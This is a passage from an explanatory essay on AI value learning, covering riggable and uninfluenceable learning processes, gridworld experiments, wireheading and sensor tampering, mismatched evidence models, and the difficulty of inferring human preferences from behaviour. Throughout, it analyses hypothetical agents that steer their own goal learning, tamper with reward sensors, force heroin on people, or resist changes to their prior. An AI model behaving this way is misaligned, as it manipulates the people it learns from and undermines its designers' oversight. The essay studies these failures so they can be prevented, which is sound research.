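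The stricter test asks whether there is such a fact. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η gives the probability of each goal in each environment, and the process only adds the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in:

ρ(U | h) = Σ_μ P(μ | h) × η(U | μ)

The agent's actions affect how much it finds out about μ, but they have no effect on η.

The weaker test looks only at averages. Goals are functions, so they can be averaged like numbers, and Ū(h) = Σ_U ρ(U | h) × U is the average goal that the process returns after history h. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history k, the expected value

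Σ_h P(h | k, π) × Ū(h)

is the same for every policy π. When there are only two candidate goals, this means that no policy changes the probability of either. Every uninfluenceable process passes, because averaging its formula over histories leaves only the agent's present beliefs about the environment and η, neither of which depends on later actions. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to goals. But some processes pass the weaker test and fail the stricter one.

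### One question, three priors

In the paper's main example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. Banking is easier to do well at, so it is worth 10 to a child who has learned that goal, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who has learned that one. There are four possible environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the father's. The learning process stays the same throughout, and only the child's prior changes.

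Suppose first that the child knows the parents agree, and gives BB and DD a probability of one half each. The process is uninfluenceable because the right career is banking in BB and medicine in DD, and asking either parent reveals which environment the child is in.

Now suppose the child gives each of the four environments a probability of one quarter. Whichever parent it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "banker", so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of banking while BB and BD are both still possible. η can match this certainty only if it gives banking a probability of 1 in BD. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires η to give medicine a probability of 1 in BD. No η can do both, so in BD there is no fact about the right career until the child chooses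 which parent to ask.

Finally, suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking her yields 10 and asking him yields 1, so the child asks her. The process is riggable, and the child is in the same position as the robot that asked the customer's brother instead of his wife.

The rule "do what your parent tells you" isn't enough to determine which of these cases applies, because that also depends on the child's beliefs about its parents, which may be wrong. If a child mistakenly thinks its parents always agree, its learning process is uninfluenceable by definition, even if its choice of parent actually decides its career. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* worried that if an agent can plainly influence the goal in its actual environment, a prior that rules this out must contain some strange assumptions, which could make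 the agent unsafe or very inefficient.

### Reversing a goal without changing its odds

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why the weaker test isn't enough. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and wants white to win, and if it lands tails, it plays black and wants black to win. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps which side it will want to win, but not which side it will play. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because it will then want its opponent to win, and losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

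The chess process satisfies the assumption in the last step of the derivation, that P(U | π) = P(U), because the swap changes which goal goes with which situation without changing the probability of each goal. The current and future estimates therefore agree that the agent should make the swap. So an agent whose two estimates agree can still tamper with its goal. A fixed referent prevents this because it keeps the goal the same in each possible world, not just the overall probability of each goal.

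Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, gave the example of a student, Sandra, who has to find out a project's deadline from her teacher, Trisha. Sandra expects to hear "later this week", so she asks whether the project is due next week or the week after, and Trisha says "next week". This is ordinary rigging, but Sandra could also manipulate Trisha into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, without changing the overall mix of deadlines. The weaker test would miss this, and Shah thought that uninfluenceability would probably allow it too, depending on the exact formalisation. The paper's definition rules it out as long as a project's difficulty counts as part of the environment, because η then fixes the probability of each deadline for each project.

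### The partial converse

The two tests are more alike than the chess example suggests. According to the paper's Theorem 4, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart may need a larger set of environments and a new prior over them. But the new prior predicts the same observations as the old one, and the average goal after every history is the same. An agent would therefore score every policy the same under both processes and behave the same way.

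Armstrong later illustrated this with a ghost. Suppose the child thinks all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Now suppose instead that the parents' answers come from a ghost, which has its own view of what the child should do and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child still has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so it can't distinguish the two stories by anything it observes. But in the ghost story there is a fact about the right career before the child asks, and the process is uninfluenceable.

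The paper's construction instead keeps the four original environments and changes the goals. In BB the goal becomes 1.5 times the banker goal minus 0.5 times the doctor goal, and in BD it becomes half of each. After the mother says "banker", these two environments are equally likely, and the average of their goals is the banker goal. But nobody proposed the new BB goal as something the child might want.

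An agent with the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess player's learning process would still make the swap, because the counterpart leads to the same behaviour. The counterpart's set of environments would have to include some in which the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent makes the swap, and Armstrong concedes in his post that the larger set may contain "impossible" environments. Passing the stricter test is therefore reassuring only if the agent has reason to take the environments seriously.

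Armstrong's later argument distinguishes the processes in practice by what happens when the agent learns something new. Suppose the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely finds the mother's diary and reads that she would say "banker". That leaves only BB and BD, so asking the mother will certainly lead to banking, while asking the father still gives even odds. The expected scores are 10 and 5.5, so the child asks the mother, and the process has become riggable. The earlier balance between BD and DB was a coincidence that almost any real information would upset. In the ghost story, however, finding the ghost's diary changes the odds for both parents at once. An unriggable process that stays unriggable whatever true information the agent receives is uninfluenceable.

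Armstrong had found the same weakness in *Reward function learning* (2018), in which a household robot can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant answers at random, and the robot obeys whichever of them it asks first. The process is unriggable as long as the robot can't predict the adult's answer. Once it knows that the adult will say "cook", no starting probability keeps the process unriggable. If the robot starts by giving "cook" a probability of one half, it knows that asking the adult will make it certain. If it starts out certain of "cook", it knows that asking the infant will lower that probability on average.

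The post also warns that an uninfluenceable process needn't be a good one. "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so are "do what the infant says" and any process that never learns anything. The commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a similar example, in which the agent's goal is fixed from the start as the amount its human teacher smiles. The agent can't change this goal, but it has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concluded that this line of mathematical work was probably a dead end. That seems too harsh, since the fault is in the choice of goal and the tests concern only how an agent learns one. Still, designers can't treat passing the tests as evidence that people are safe from manipulation.

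The stricter property also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want the stricter property have to settle a great deal in advance. In the 2018 post, Armstrong suggested that a little rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other advantages, and that it would be useful to measure the amount of rigging.

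### Losing by every standard

A riggable learning process can make an agent do something stranger than choose a convenient goal. A comment on the earlier post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can either give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it will see a look of ecstasy and learn a goal that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will learn a goal that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking. Both goals score asking 2 points higher than giving heroin. But the agent compares the 5 it would get for giving heroin with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives the heroin.

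Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows one policy although another would certainly have turned out better by every goal it might learn. The child can do this. Suppose the child is sure the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother lowers its reward by 1 under either goal. It still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by doing so and only 1 by asking the father, even though asking her gives less reward than asking him under either goal.

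The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows its highest-scoring policy. Theorem 7 adds that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its candidate goals makes the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each goal with another while preserving mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two goals becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

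The proof builds a case much like the heroin one. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different expected goals. The proof relabels the first goal so that it assigns 1 to everything that can follow a and 2 to everything that can follow b, and relabels the second so that it assigns −1 and 0. Under either goal, b scores 1 higher than a. But taking a leads to the first goal and a score of 1, while taking b leads to the second and a score of 0, so the agent takes a.

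The theorem doesn't mean that every riggable agent will behave this way with the goals it actually has. If asking the mother carried no extra penalty, the child would still rig the process but would sacrifice nothing. Designers who see an agent act against all of its candidate goals can conclude that its learning process is riggable, but never seeing this doesn't show that the process can't be rigged.

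*Reward function learning* describes a related behavior, in which the agent justifies what it has already done. A robot can cook pizzas or wash off mud, and a lever determines which is its goal. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas, go to the lever, set it to "cooking" and stop. The trip to the lever only makes the pizzas count. By both goals, the robot would do better to cook and then stop.

The same post proves another version of the agreement between current and future estimates, for a robot that earns rewards along the way. The robot can value each reward by its estimate of the goal at that moment or by its estimate at the end. If the process is unriggable, the expected totals under the two methods differ only by a constant that later actions can't change, so the same actions are best under both. The totals can still differ by other amounts on a particular run. A robot that cooks while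 it thinks cooking and washing are equally likely to be right gets half credit under the first method, but full credit or none under the second.

### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money lies directly to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Collecting the money is worth 10 under the banker goal, collecting the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal, and every move subtracts 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it hears fixes its goal. If it hasn't asked anyone, it gives each goal a probability of one half.

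The agent learned through Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to from each state. There were 36 states, one for each combination of square and belief (banker, doctor or undecided). The agent acted at random 10% of the time, and the researchers ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared this standard agent with a second one, built by a counterfactual method, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They also used the mother's answer as the standard of correctness.

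| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the correct goal | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
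| Both will say the same thing, with even odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer, but its learning process counts the answer only once she has given it. The agent therefore makes a pointless trip of four extra moves. Going straight north would have been better under both goals, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

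The second case is worse. As long as the agent asks neither parent, the money is worth half of 10 to it, or 4.9 after the penalty for one move. If it asked, it would have to settle for the stethoscope. So it avoids both parents and takes the money, which is worth nothing under the goal both would have given it.

In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is closer. When he and the mother disagree, which happens half the time, the agent collects the wrong object and scores −0.3 by her standard. This result depends heavily on treating the mother as correct. If the father's answer had been the standard, the agent that asked him would have scored 5.2 and the comparison agent 2.25. The experiment shows that the two parents are not interchangeable, but it can't show which one the agent should have asked. The second case doesn't have this problem, because both parents give the same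 answer.

Anyone could work out these best policies by hand, and the researchers wrote the faulty learning process into the agent, so the results don't indicate how often real systems would behave this way. They do show that an agent can exploit its own learning process without understanding it. The agent found the pointless question and the convenient silence by ordinary trial and error, because those policies scored highest.

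Shah's diagnosis in the Alignment Newsletter fits the experiments well. Training improves the agent's choice of actions but leaves its update rule unchanged, so the agent learns to exploit the rule. In Shah's example, a robot infers that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats, apples or bananas. The robot can grip apples more easily, so it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple, and concludes that she likes apples. Shah argued that designers should train the choice of actions and the update rule together, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the robot gains by finding out what the person really wants.

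Armstrong replied that it is hard to tell whether one has done this. "Start at even odds between cake and death, and update on what the programmer says" looks like a prior with an update rule, but the agent can rig it completely by influencing the programmer. He suggested treating the paper as a check on processes that look like this. If such a process is also unriggable, then under certain assumptions it concerns something the agent cannot influence.

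### When the right option is the hard one

Armstrong had come across the gap between average and actual goals six years before the paper, in a third version of the cake-or-death problem. The agent has one try at either making one cake or causing one death, and it considers the two goals equally likely. One task is certain to succeed and the other succeeds one time in ten, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks a task at random, it succeeds with probability 0.55. A success is worth something half the time, so the expected value is 0.275.

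Now the agent overhears someone it trusts say that "the true morality is the hard task". Either cake is right and hard to make, or death is right and hard to cause. The agent still gives each goal a probability of one half, so hearing this doesn't violate Armstrong's requirement that no action change the expected probability of a goal. But the agent's prospects are much worse, because it can't expect more than 0.1 even if it learns everything else. Armstrong concluded that the agent would rather not have heard the sentence, and might manipulate or even murder the speaker to avoid hearing it.

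Several commenters objected that an ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't avoid bad news. One asked whether an agent that had hoped for a utility of 1, and then learned from a trusted person that it would get only 0.1, would wish it had killed that person. The numbers in Armstrong's example support the objection. If the speaker is equally likely to say "the easy task" or "the hard task", the agent can pick either task and expect 0.5 after hearing "easy", but can expect only 0.05 after hearing "hard". The average is 0.275, which is also what the agent expects if it never listens. If it knew beforehand that the speaker would say "hard", it would already expect 0.05, so it would gain nothing by refusing to listen.

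Armstrong accepted this for standard Bayesian agents, but replied that an agent still loading its values needn't be one, and that conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to such mixed statements "unless we put it there by hand". He compared the agent to a child who knows that his mother would forbid him to take a cookie. The child thinks taking it becomes wrong only when she says so, so he takes it without asking. Similarly, an agent might know what the speaker was about to say but not count it until it had heard the words. It would keep its 0.275 by not listening.

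To close the gap, Armstrong extended the requirement. Let φ be any statement built from claims that particular goals are correct and from facts that the agent's actions don't affect. Then for any two actions a and b,

E[P(φ) | a] = E[P(φ) | b]

In the example, φ is "either cake is correct and hard, or death is correct and hard". The condition requires that if an agent knows listening would lead it to believe φ, it already believes φ without listening. Armstrong felt it was sufficient, but he had felt the same about the simpler condition, and he said his intuition about this was probably unreliable.

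The extended condition also rules out the chess player. When φ is "the coin lands heads and the agent wants white to win", its probability is one half if the agent leaves its goal alone and zero if it makes the swap. An agent with a fixed referent meets the extended condition on the same terms as the simpler one, provided its choice of action also gives no evidence about the facts in φ.

### The same distinction in causal diagrams

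Everitt and colleagues reach similar conclusions by drawing diagrams in which arrows show what directly affects what. An agent can have a reason to influence something for its effects only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to what the agent is trying to maximise. They divide what the agent encounters into states, which it evaluates by its goal, and data, which only provide information about the goal.

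In the design called direct learning, the user's intended goal is modeled as something the agent can't influence, and the data affect the outcome only through the agent's later actions. The agent's only possible reason to interfere with the data is therefore to make them more informative. This result assumes that the data have no side effects on the state of the world, that the intended goal doesn't depend on the data, and that the data reveal nothing about how the world works.

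*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how to translate between the two accounts. The rule that estimates the goal from the data corresponds to ρ. The environment in Armstrong's account corresponds to the environment and the user's intended goal combined, since to the agent the user's goal is one more unknown fact about the world. When the process is uninfluenceable, the two diagrams look almost the same.

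Everitt and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is what Armstrong and his co-authors call unriggable. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested a comparison with medical trials. A treatment can have no effect on average because it helps some patients and harms others equally, or it can have no effect on any individual patient. In Armstrong's terms, an unriggable process is like the first treatment and an uninfluenceable process is like the second. For the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely, asking the mother instead of the father changes the result in BD and in DB, but in opposite directions.

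A diagram can't represent this kind of cancellation, because it would show an arrow from the child's choice to its career whether or not the probabilities make the effects balance. But designers can draw the diagram without knowing the probabilities, and if it has no path from the agent's actions to its goal, they don't have to worry that a diary will create one. An arrow shows only that an influence is possible, so the diagrams can rule incentives out but can't establish that an agent has them.

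Neither account removes the agent's interest in learning more. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn what the user wants. The answers might be perfectly informative, and the agent would have done nothing to change its goal.

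## Priors and evidence models that let the agent steer its beliefs

An agent whose goal is a fixed fact still needs beliefs about that fact. Its designers give it a prior over goals and an evidence model, and one objection to value learning is that the agent could manipulate these to reach a convenient conclusion. A "manipulable prior" could mean any of three things:

- The prior over goals depends on what the agent does, as it does for the robot that lets whichever relative it asks settle where the item belongs.
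- The evidence model disagrees with the agent's own predictions, so the agent expects to hear one thing but updates as though it had expected another.
- The prior and the evidence model form a single coherent distribution that is simply wrong about people.

If the prior depends on the agent's action, the last step of the derivation fails because P(U | π) varies with π. A mismatch between the evidence model and the agent's predictions has the same effect, though less obviously, and gives the agent a motive to tamper even if its goal is a fixed fact. A coherent but wrong prior leads the agent to make confident mistakes but gives it no motive to tamper.

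### An adviser who nearly always says "death"

This constructed example uses the payoffs of the cake-or-death problem. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it gives each possible goal, cake or death, a probability of one half. Before acting, it may ask an adviser which goal is right. Its updating rule treats him as 90% reliable, so hearing "death" would raise its probability for death to 0.9, and hearing "cake" would lower it to 0.1. But the agent also knows the adviser's habits, and its world model gives a 99% chance that he will say "death" whichever goal is right.

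To score the question, the agent takes the odds of each answer from its world model and its later beliefs from its updating rule. Its expected posterior for death is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892

although its prior is 0.5. If he says "death", it will cause three deaths and value them at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If he says "cake", it will make a cake and value it at 0.9. Asking therefore looks worth

0.99 × 2.7 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 2.68

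In fact the adviser's answer has nothing to do with which goal is right, so the odds should stay even whatever he says. Three deaths are then worth 1.5 and a cake 0.5, so asking is really worth 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.49, slightly less than the 1.5 from not asking. Yet the agent would give up as much as 1.18 to consult him.

Now suppose a second adviser really is right 90% of the time, and both the world model and the updating rule use that figure. She is equally likely to say either word, so asking her is worth 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8. The agent still prefers to ask the man, whose answer is useless. It would also gain by bribing the woman to say "death", as long as it kept updating as if she were reliable.

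### Why a single distribution prevents this

Let P stand for the agent's predictions and Q for its prior over goals together with its evidence model. If the agent takes action a and then observes o, its expected posterior for a goal U is

Σ_o P(o | a) × Q(U | o, a) = Q(U) × Σ_o Q(o | U, a) × [P(o | a) / Q(o | a)]

The ratio in brackets is the probability the agent assigns to an observation divided by the probability its evidence model assigns to it. For the man's answers, the evidence model gives each word a probability of 0.5, so the ratio is 1.98 for "death" and 0.02 for "cake". The agent can raise its expected probability for a goal by seeking out observations that favour that goal and have a ratio above 1.

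An agent with one joint distribution has only one probability for each observation, so the ratio is always 1, the sum is 1, and the expected posterior equals the prior. Such an agent's beliefs about the man must be consistent. It can believe that he says "death" 99% of the time regardless of the truth, in which case it learns nothing from him, or that he is 90% reliable, in which case it must also expect him to say "cake" half the time.

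| The agent's beliefs about the man | Score for asking him | Score for asking the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "death" at 99%, but updates as if he were 90% reliable | 2.68 | 1.8 |
| One distribution, in which his answer is uninformative | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| One distribution, in which he is 90% reliable | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The agent in the last row is mistaken, and it will actually get 1.49 if it asks the man. But it sees no advantage in asking him rather than the woman, or in changing what either of them says.

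Armstrong and Christiano's exchange about the delivery robot's switches, in the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), also dealt with mistaken models. Christiano considered a case in which designers wrongly assume people always report their preferences correctly, and the agent could easily make someone say they like death. He argued that if hearing this would change the agent's mind, the agent must not have recognised that its own action produced the words, so it can't have planned the action to produce them. He could think of only two ways to get the manipulation. Designers could write the updating rule directly instead of deriving it from a model, or they could make the person's preferences depend on what the agent does.

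Jessica Taylor, another participant, wrote out the kind of agent that Armstrong seemed to have in mind, with one model for predicting what people do and another, the evidence model, for interpreting it. In Taylor's example, there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving it is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't, and the evidence model assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time. An agent with only the evidence model expects 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 from giving heroin. It doesn't give any, because it would learn just as much by asking. A second agent also has a separate predictive model, on which anyone who has received heroin will say they like it. This agent expects that giving heroin will raise its probability that the person likes it to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, so giving heroin scores about 2.3.

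Taylor said that nobody had proposed such a design as a good way to learn human values, and Christiano asked why anyone would want two models. Shah warned that a mismatch could still arise unintentionally if designers train an agent's choice of actions but not its update rule. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* quotes comments in which he calls these two parts the controller and the estimator. Designers who keep them separate therefore need to check that both make the same predictions.

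### A hundred and one advisers

Another of Armstrong's cases shows how far an agent might go to steer its beliefs. One hundred people would answer "cake" and one would answer "death", and the agent knows each person's answer. It may choose whom to ask, or ask nobody. Before it asks, it also raises the next generation of 1,000 people and can decide how many of them will give each answer.

If the answer itself determines which goal is right, the prior depends on the agent's action, and the agent asks the one person who says "death". It does the same if the goal is a fixed fact but its updating rule treats everybody as 90% reliable, because asking that person scores 2.7. If it had to ask one of the original 101 people at random, asking would score only about 0.92, so it would choose not to ask and take 1.5. But if it could first raise 1,000 more people to say "death", asking at random would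 score about 2.54, so it would raise them in order to get that answer.

None of this helps an agent that uses a single joint distribution. The agent knows that 100 out of 101 people say "cake", so if their answers are evidence, it should lean towards cake before it speaks to anyone. It learns nothing new by asking the one dissenter, and the answers of people it raised to say "death" reflect its own decision.

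### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a remedy for an agent that keeps its predictions and its evidence model separate. Wireheading means interfering with one's own reward signal. In the paper's set-up, a judge rates the state of the world by the true utility function, but the agent sees only the signal that reaches its sensors, and it can alter the sensors. The agent treats this signal as evidence about the judge's utility function rather than as something to maximise. It rules out every candidate function that would have given a different rating.

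They write B for the agent's predictions and C for its beliefs about the utility function. The agent takes one action a, reaches a state s and observes a reward r, and it scores the action by its future estimate:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states, rewards and utility functions. Treating reward as evidence turns out to achieve nothing by itself. After observing r in state s, the agent keeps only the functions that assign r to s, so its estimate of the state's utility is exactly r. Its score for an action is therefore the reward it expects to observe, and it will set its sensors to the maximum just as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

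In their chess example, the agent gives a probability of two thirds to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing, and one third to a function that assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, only the function that favours losing fits the evidence. The agent becomes certain of that function and scores 1, rather than the 0 it would get from a neutral position. It has chosen evidence that supports the less likely goal because that goal is easier to satisfy.

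Everitt and Hutter stop this by limiting which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r. In other words, the ratio in the formula for the expected posterior has to be 1. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails the test, because the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty while its beliefs about the utility function make that reward only one third likely. For allowed actions, the expected posterior equals the prior, a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, and the score reduces to

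V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

Losing now scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The reduced formula scores by the current estimate. But an agent built to use it from the start would, over several steps, either never learn or have the usual motive for lock-in. An agent that scores by its future estimate, and takes only actions for which the two estimates agree, is meant to avoid both problems.

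The constraint is attractive because designers only have to query the agent's probabilities. They don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, or find out from the agent's internal state whether it has altered its sensors. In a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, the ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the highest reading. The constrained agent calculated C from its own predictions in two states where the sensor was known to work. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed it to choose only states with a working sensor.

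The guarantee assumes that B and C agree wherever the sensors are intact, that at least one action passes the test, and that the agent does not damage its sensors by accident. The theorem covers only one action and one reward, and the paper leaves open what happens if B and C agree only approximately.

Passing the test also doesn't mean that the signal is sound. If the two utility functions in the chess example were equally likely, the agent could reverse the sensor, swapping 1 and −1. Each reading would be as likely as before but would point to the wrong function. Everitt and Hutter list this reversal among the allowed actions in their own example, although their definition seems to exclude it after a loss because the odds there are two to one. They argue that in such cases the agent has no incentive to reverse the sensor, so it is unlikely to do so.

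The appendix considers a single joint distribution instead. Designers would have to specify how the observed signal depends on the judge's rating in every state, including states in which the agent has interfered with its sensors. According to the paper, this would probably solve the problem directly but may be too hard in most settings. The fixed-referent proposal requires the same kind of model, so its solution to tampering faces the same difficulty.

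### Wrong without tampering

Armstrong told Taylor that he meant an agent that assumes people always choose what is best for them, not an agent with two inconsistent models. The agent predicts that someone forced to take heroin will ask for more. It treats that request as rational, so it concludes that people like heroin when someone has forced it on them. The person's earlier refusals don't contradict this conclusion, because they concern a different situation.

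He developed the argument against Shah in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Shah had said that a controller cannot trick an estimator if both belong to one Bayesian agent. Armstrong answered that no trick is needed. Both parts learn that people refuse heroin when asked beforehand but accept it after being forced to take it. Both then settle on a reward function that fits these facts, and they agree that forcing heroin on people is the best policy. Bayesian reasoning makes the problem worse, because the agent has to find a goal that explains what it predicts people would do, even if it never sees anyone take heroin. A cruder learner might instead have a rule against drawing conclusions from anything done to people without their consent.

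This is a serious failure, but the agent isn't steering its beliefs. It doesn't expect its probabilities for candidate goals to shift when it gives the heroin, because it has already accepted the reward function that recommends doing so. A comment in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* describes an agent that wrongly assumes people are rational apart from random errors. It tries to learn their preferences, learns the wrong ones and acts on them, but doesn't intentionally rig the process. Shah similarly replied to Armstrong that he had claimed only that the best policy for a given prior won't rig learning relative to that prior, and he agreed that a bad prior can cause bad behaviour in other ways.

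The person who gets the heroin is harmed either way, but the distinction affects what designers should do. This agent would pass a test for unriggable learning and satisfy a constraint like Everitt and Hutter's, because its expected posterior equals its prior, so its designers have to improve the evidence model. Armstrong's examples suggest how much detail that would take. Repeatedly ordering Sichuan hot pot is normally evidence that someone likes it, but much weaker evidence if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. People may be happy for an agent to talk them into trying strawberries that they will come to love, but they would object if it did the same with heroin. The agent can't tell these two cases apart just by predicting that the person will approve afterwards.

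### Whether data can correct the prior

Evidence often eventually outweighs a wrong prior, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that evidence from human behaviour doesn't. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π.

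For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. In the simplest case, the planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. So even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not rule out a single reward function. In terms of Bayes' rule, if two pairs predict the same behaviour, then

P(p₁, R₁ | behaviour) / P(p₂, R₂ | behaviour) = P(p₁, R₁) / P(p₂, R₂)

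An agent that starts out thinking one pair is nine times as likely as the other will always think so. Asking the person doesn't help, because their answers are more behaviour. The paper also applies an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the agent follows, there is some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

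Scientists have a similar problem when several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find that some absurd pairs are very simple by this measure. One combines the planner that always produces the observed behaviour with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person actually does. For any sensible pair (p, R) there is also (−p, −R), which describes someone with the opposite values who is exactly as bad at pursuing them as the original person is good at pursuing theirs. This pair predicts the same behaviour, and its program is longer only by the instructions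 for reversing two signs.

They also argue that the sensible pair is probably much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For instance, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to record the size of this effect and that it is a bias, unlike paying more for chocolate because it tastes better.

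This part of the case is weaker, and the paper calls it a conjecture. A complicated account of human values and biases might still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, much as complicated laws of physics might be the shortest way to generate everything physicists observe. One could also "explain" the history of the universe by a law that lists every event, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. This objection does not weaken the argument from reversed signs. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for forecasting, but an agent that acted on (−p, −R) would do the opposite of what the person wants.

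On the podcast AXRP (2020), the host asked Shah about the case of reversed values, and Shah agreed that it is a real problem for a system that tries to learn people's biases and values together. He said that training such a system only to match human behaviour basically produces nonsense. Christiano's essay on the "easy goal inference problem" explains why better prediction doesn't solve this. A machine with a perfect model of what people do can imitate them, but to do better than they do, it needs a way to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, which accurate prediction doesn't provide.

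People can judge each other's values, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable, and that these can't come from observation alone. The designers of a value learner would therefore have to supply them. *Supervised Reward Inference (2025)* accepts the impossibility result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known, so that a system can learn how behaviour relates to rewards. The known rewards supply the missing information, but someone has to provide them, and the method relies on people making similar mistakes on tasks where the rewards are unknown.

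Most research on inferring rewards from behaviour instead starts from a fixed model of how people choose, such as one in which they pick better options more often but make random errors. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers know that these standard models are wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors several of the models can tolerate, and concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate them except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own. More data can then make the agent more certain of the wrong reward function.

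Small errors may be manageable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one. For example, the expert may choose more randomly or less randomly than the model assumes, which has the same effect as rescaling the reward. The loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch causes little loss, and the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as the expert's own behaviour would. This result helps little with the heroin case, where the behaviour fits a reward function far from the true one.

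Designers could also tell the agent that they tend to be overconfident. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, imagines a robot crossing a grid full of unfamiliar objects, some of which people would mind it crushing. The designers first guess that one object in twelve matters, then revise this to one in nine and later to one in six, although with hindsight they would say one in three. A robot that noticed this pattern could go straight to one in three and take a more careful route. In the comments, Wei Dai asked what would happen if the designers had given something terrible a value of zero with no uncertainty. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. The designers would have to change the prior themselves, and an agent that trusts its prior may resist that.

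## When the agent can affect what the computation returns

The current and future estimates agree only if the agent can't change what its goal refers to. Defining the goal as the output of a fixed computation doesn't guarantee this, because a fixed program f can still return different outputs f(x) for different inputs x. For example, suppose the goal is defined as "the goal that this program infers from my user's messages." The program is fixed, but an agent that can influence the messages can also influence the goal.

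### Four kinds of input

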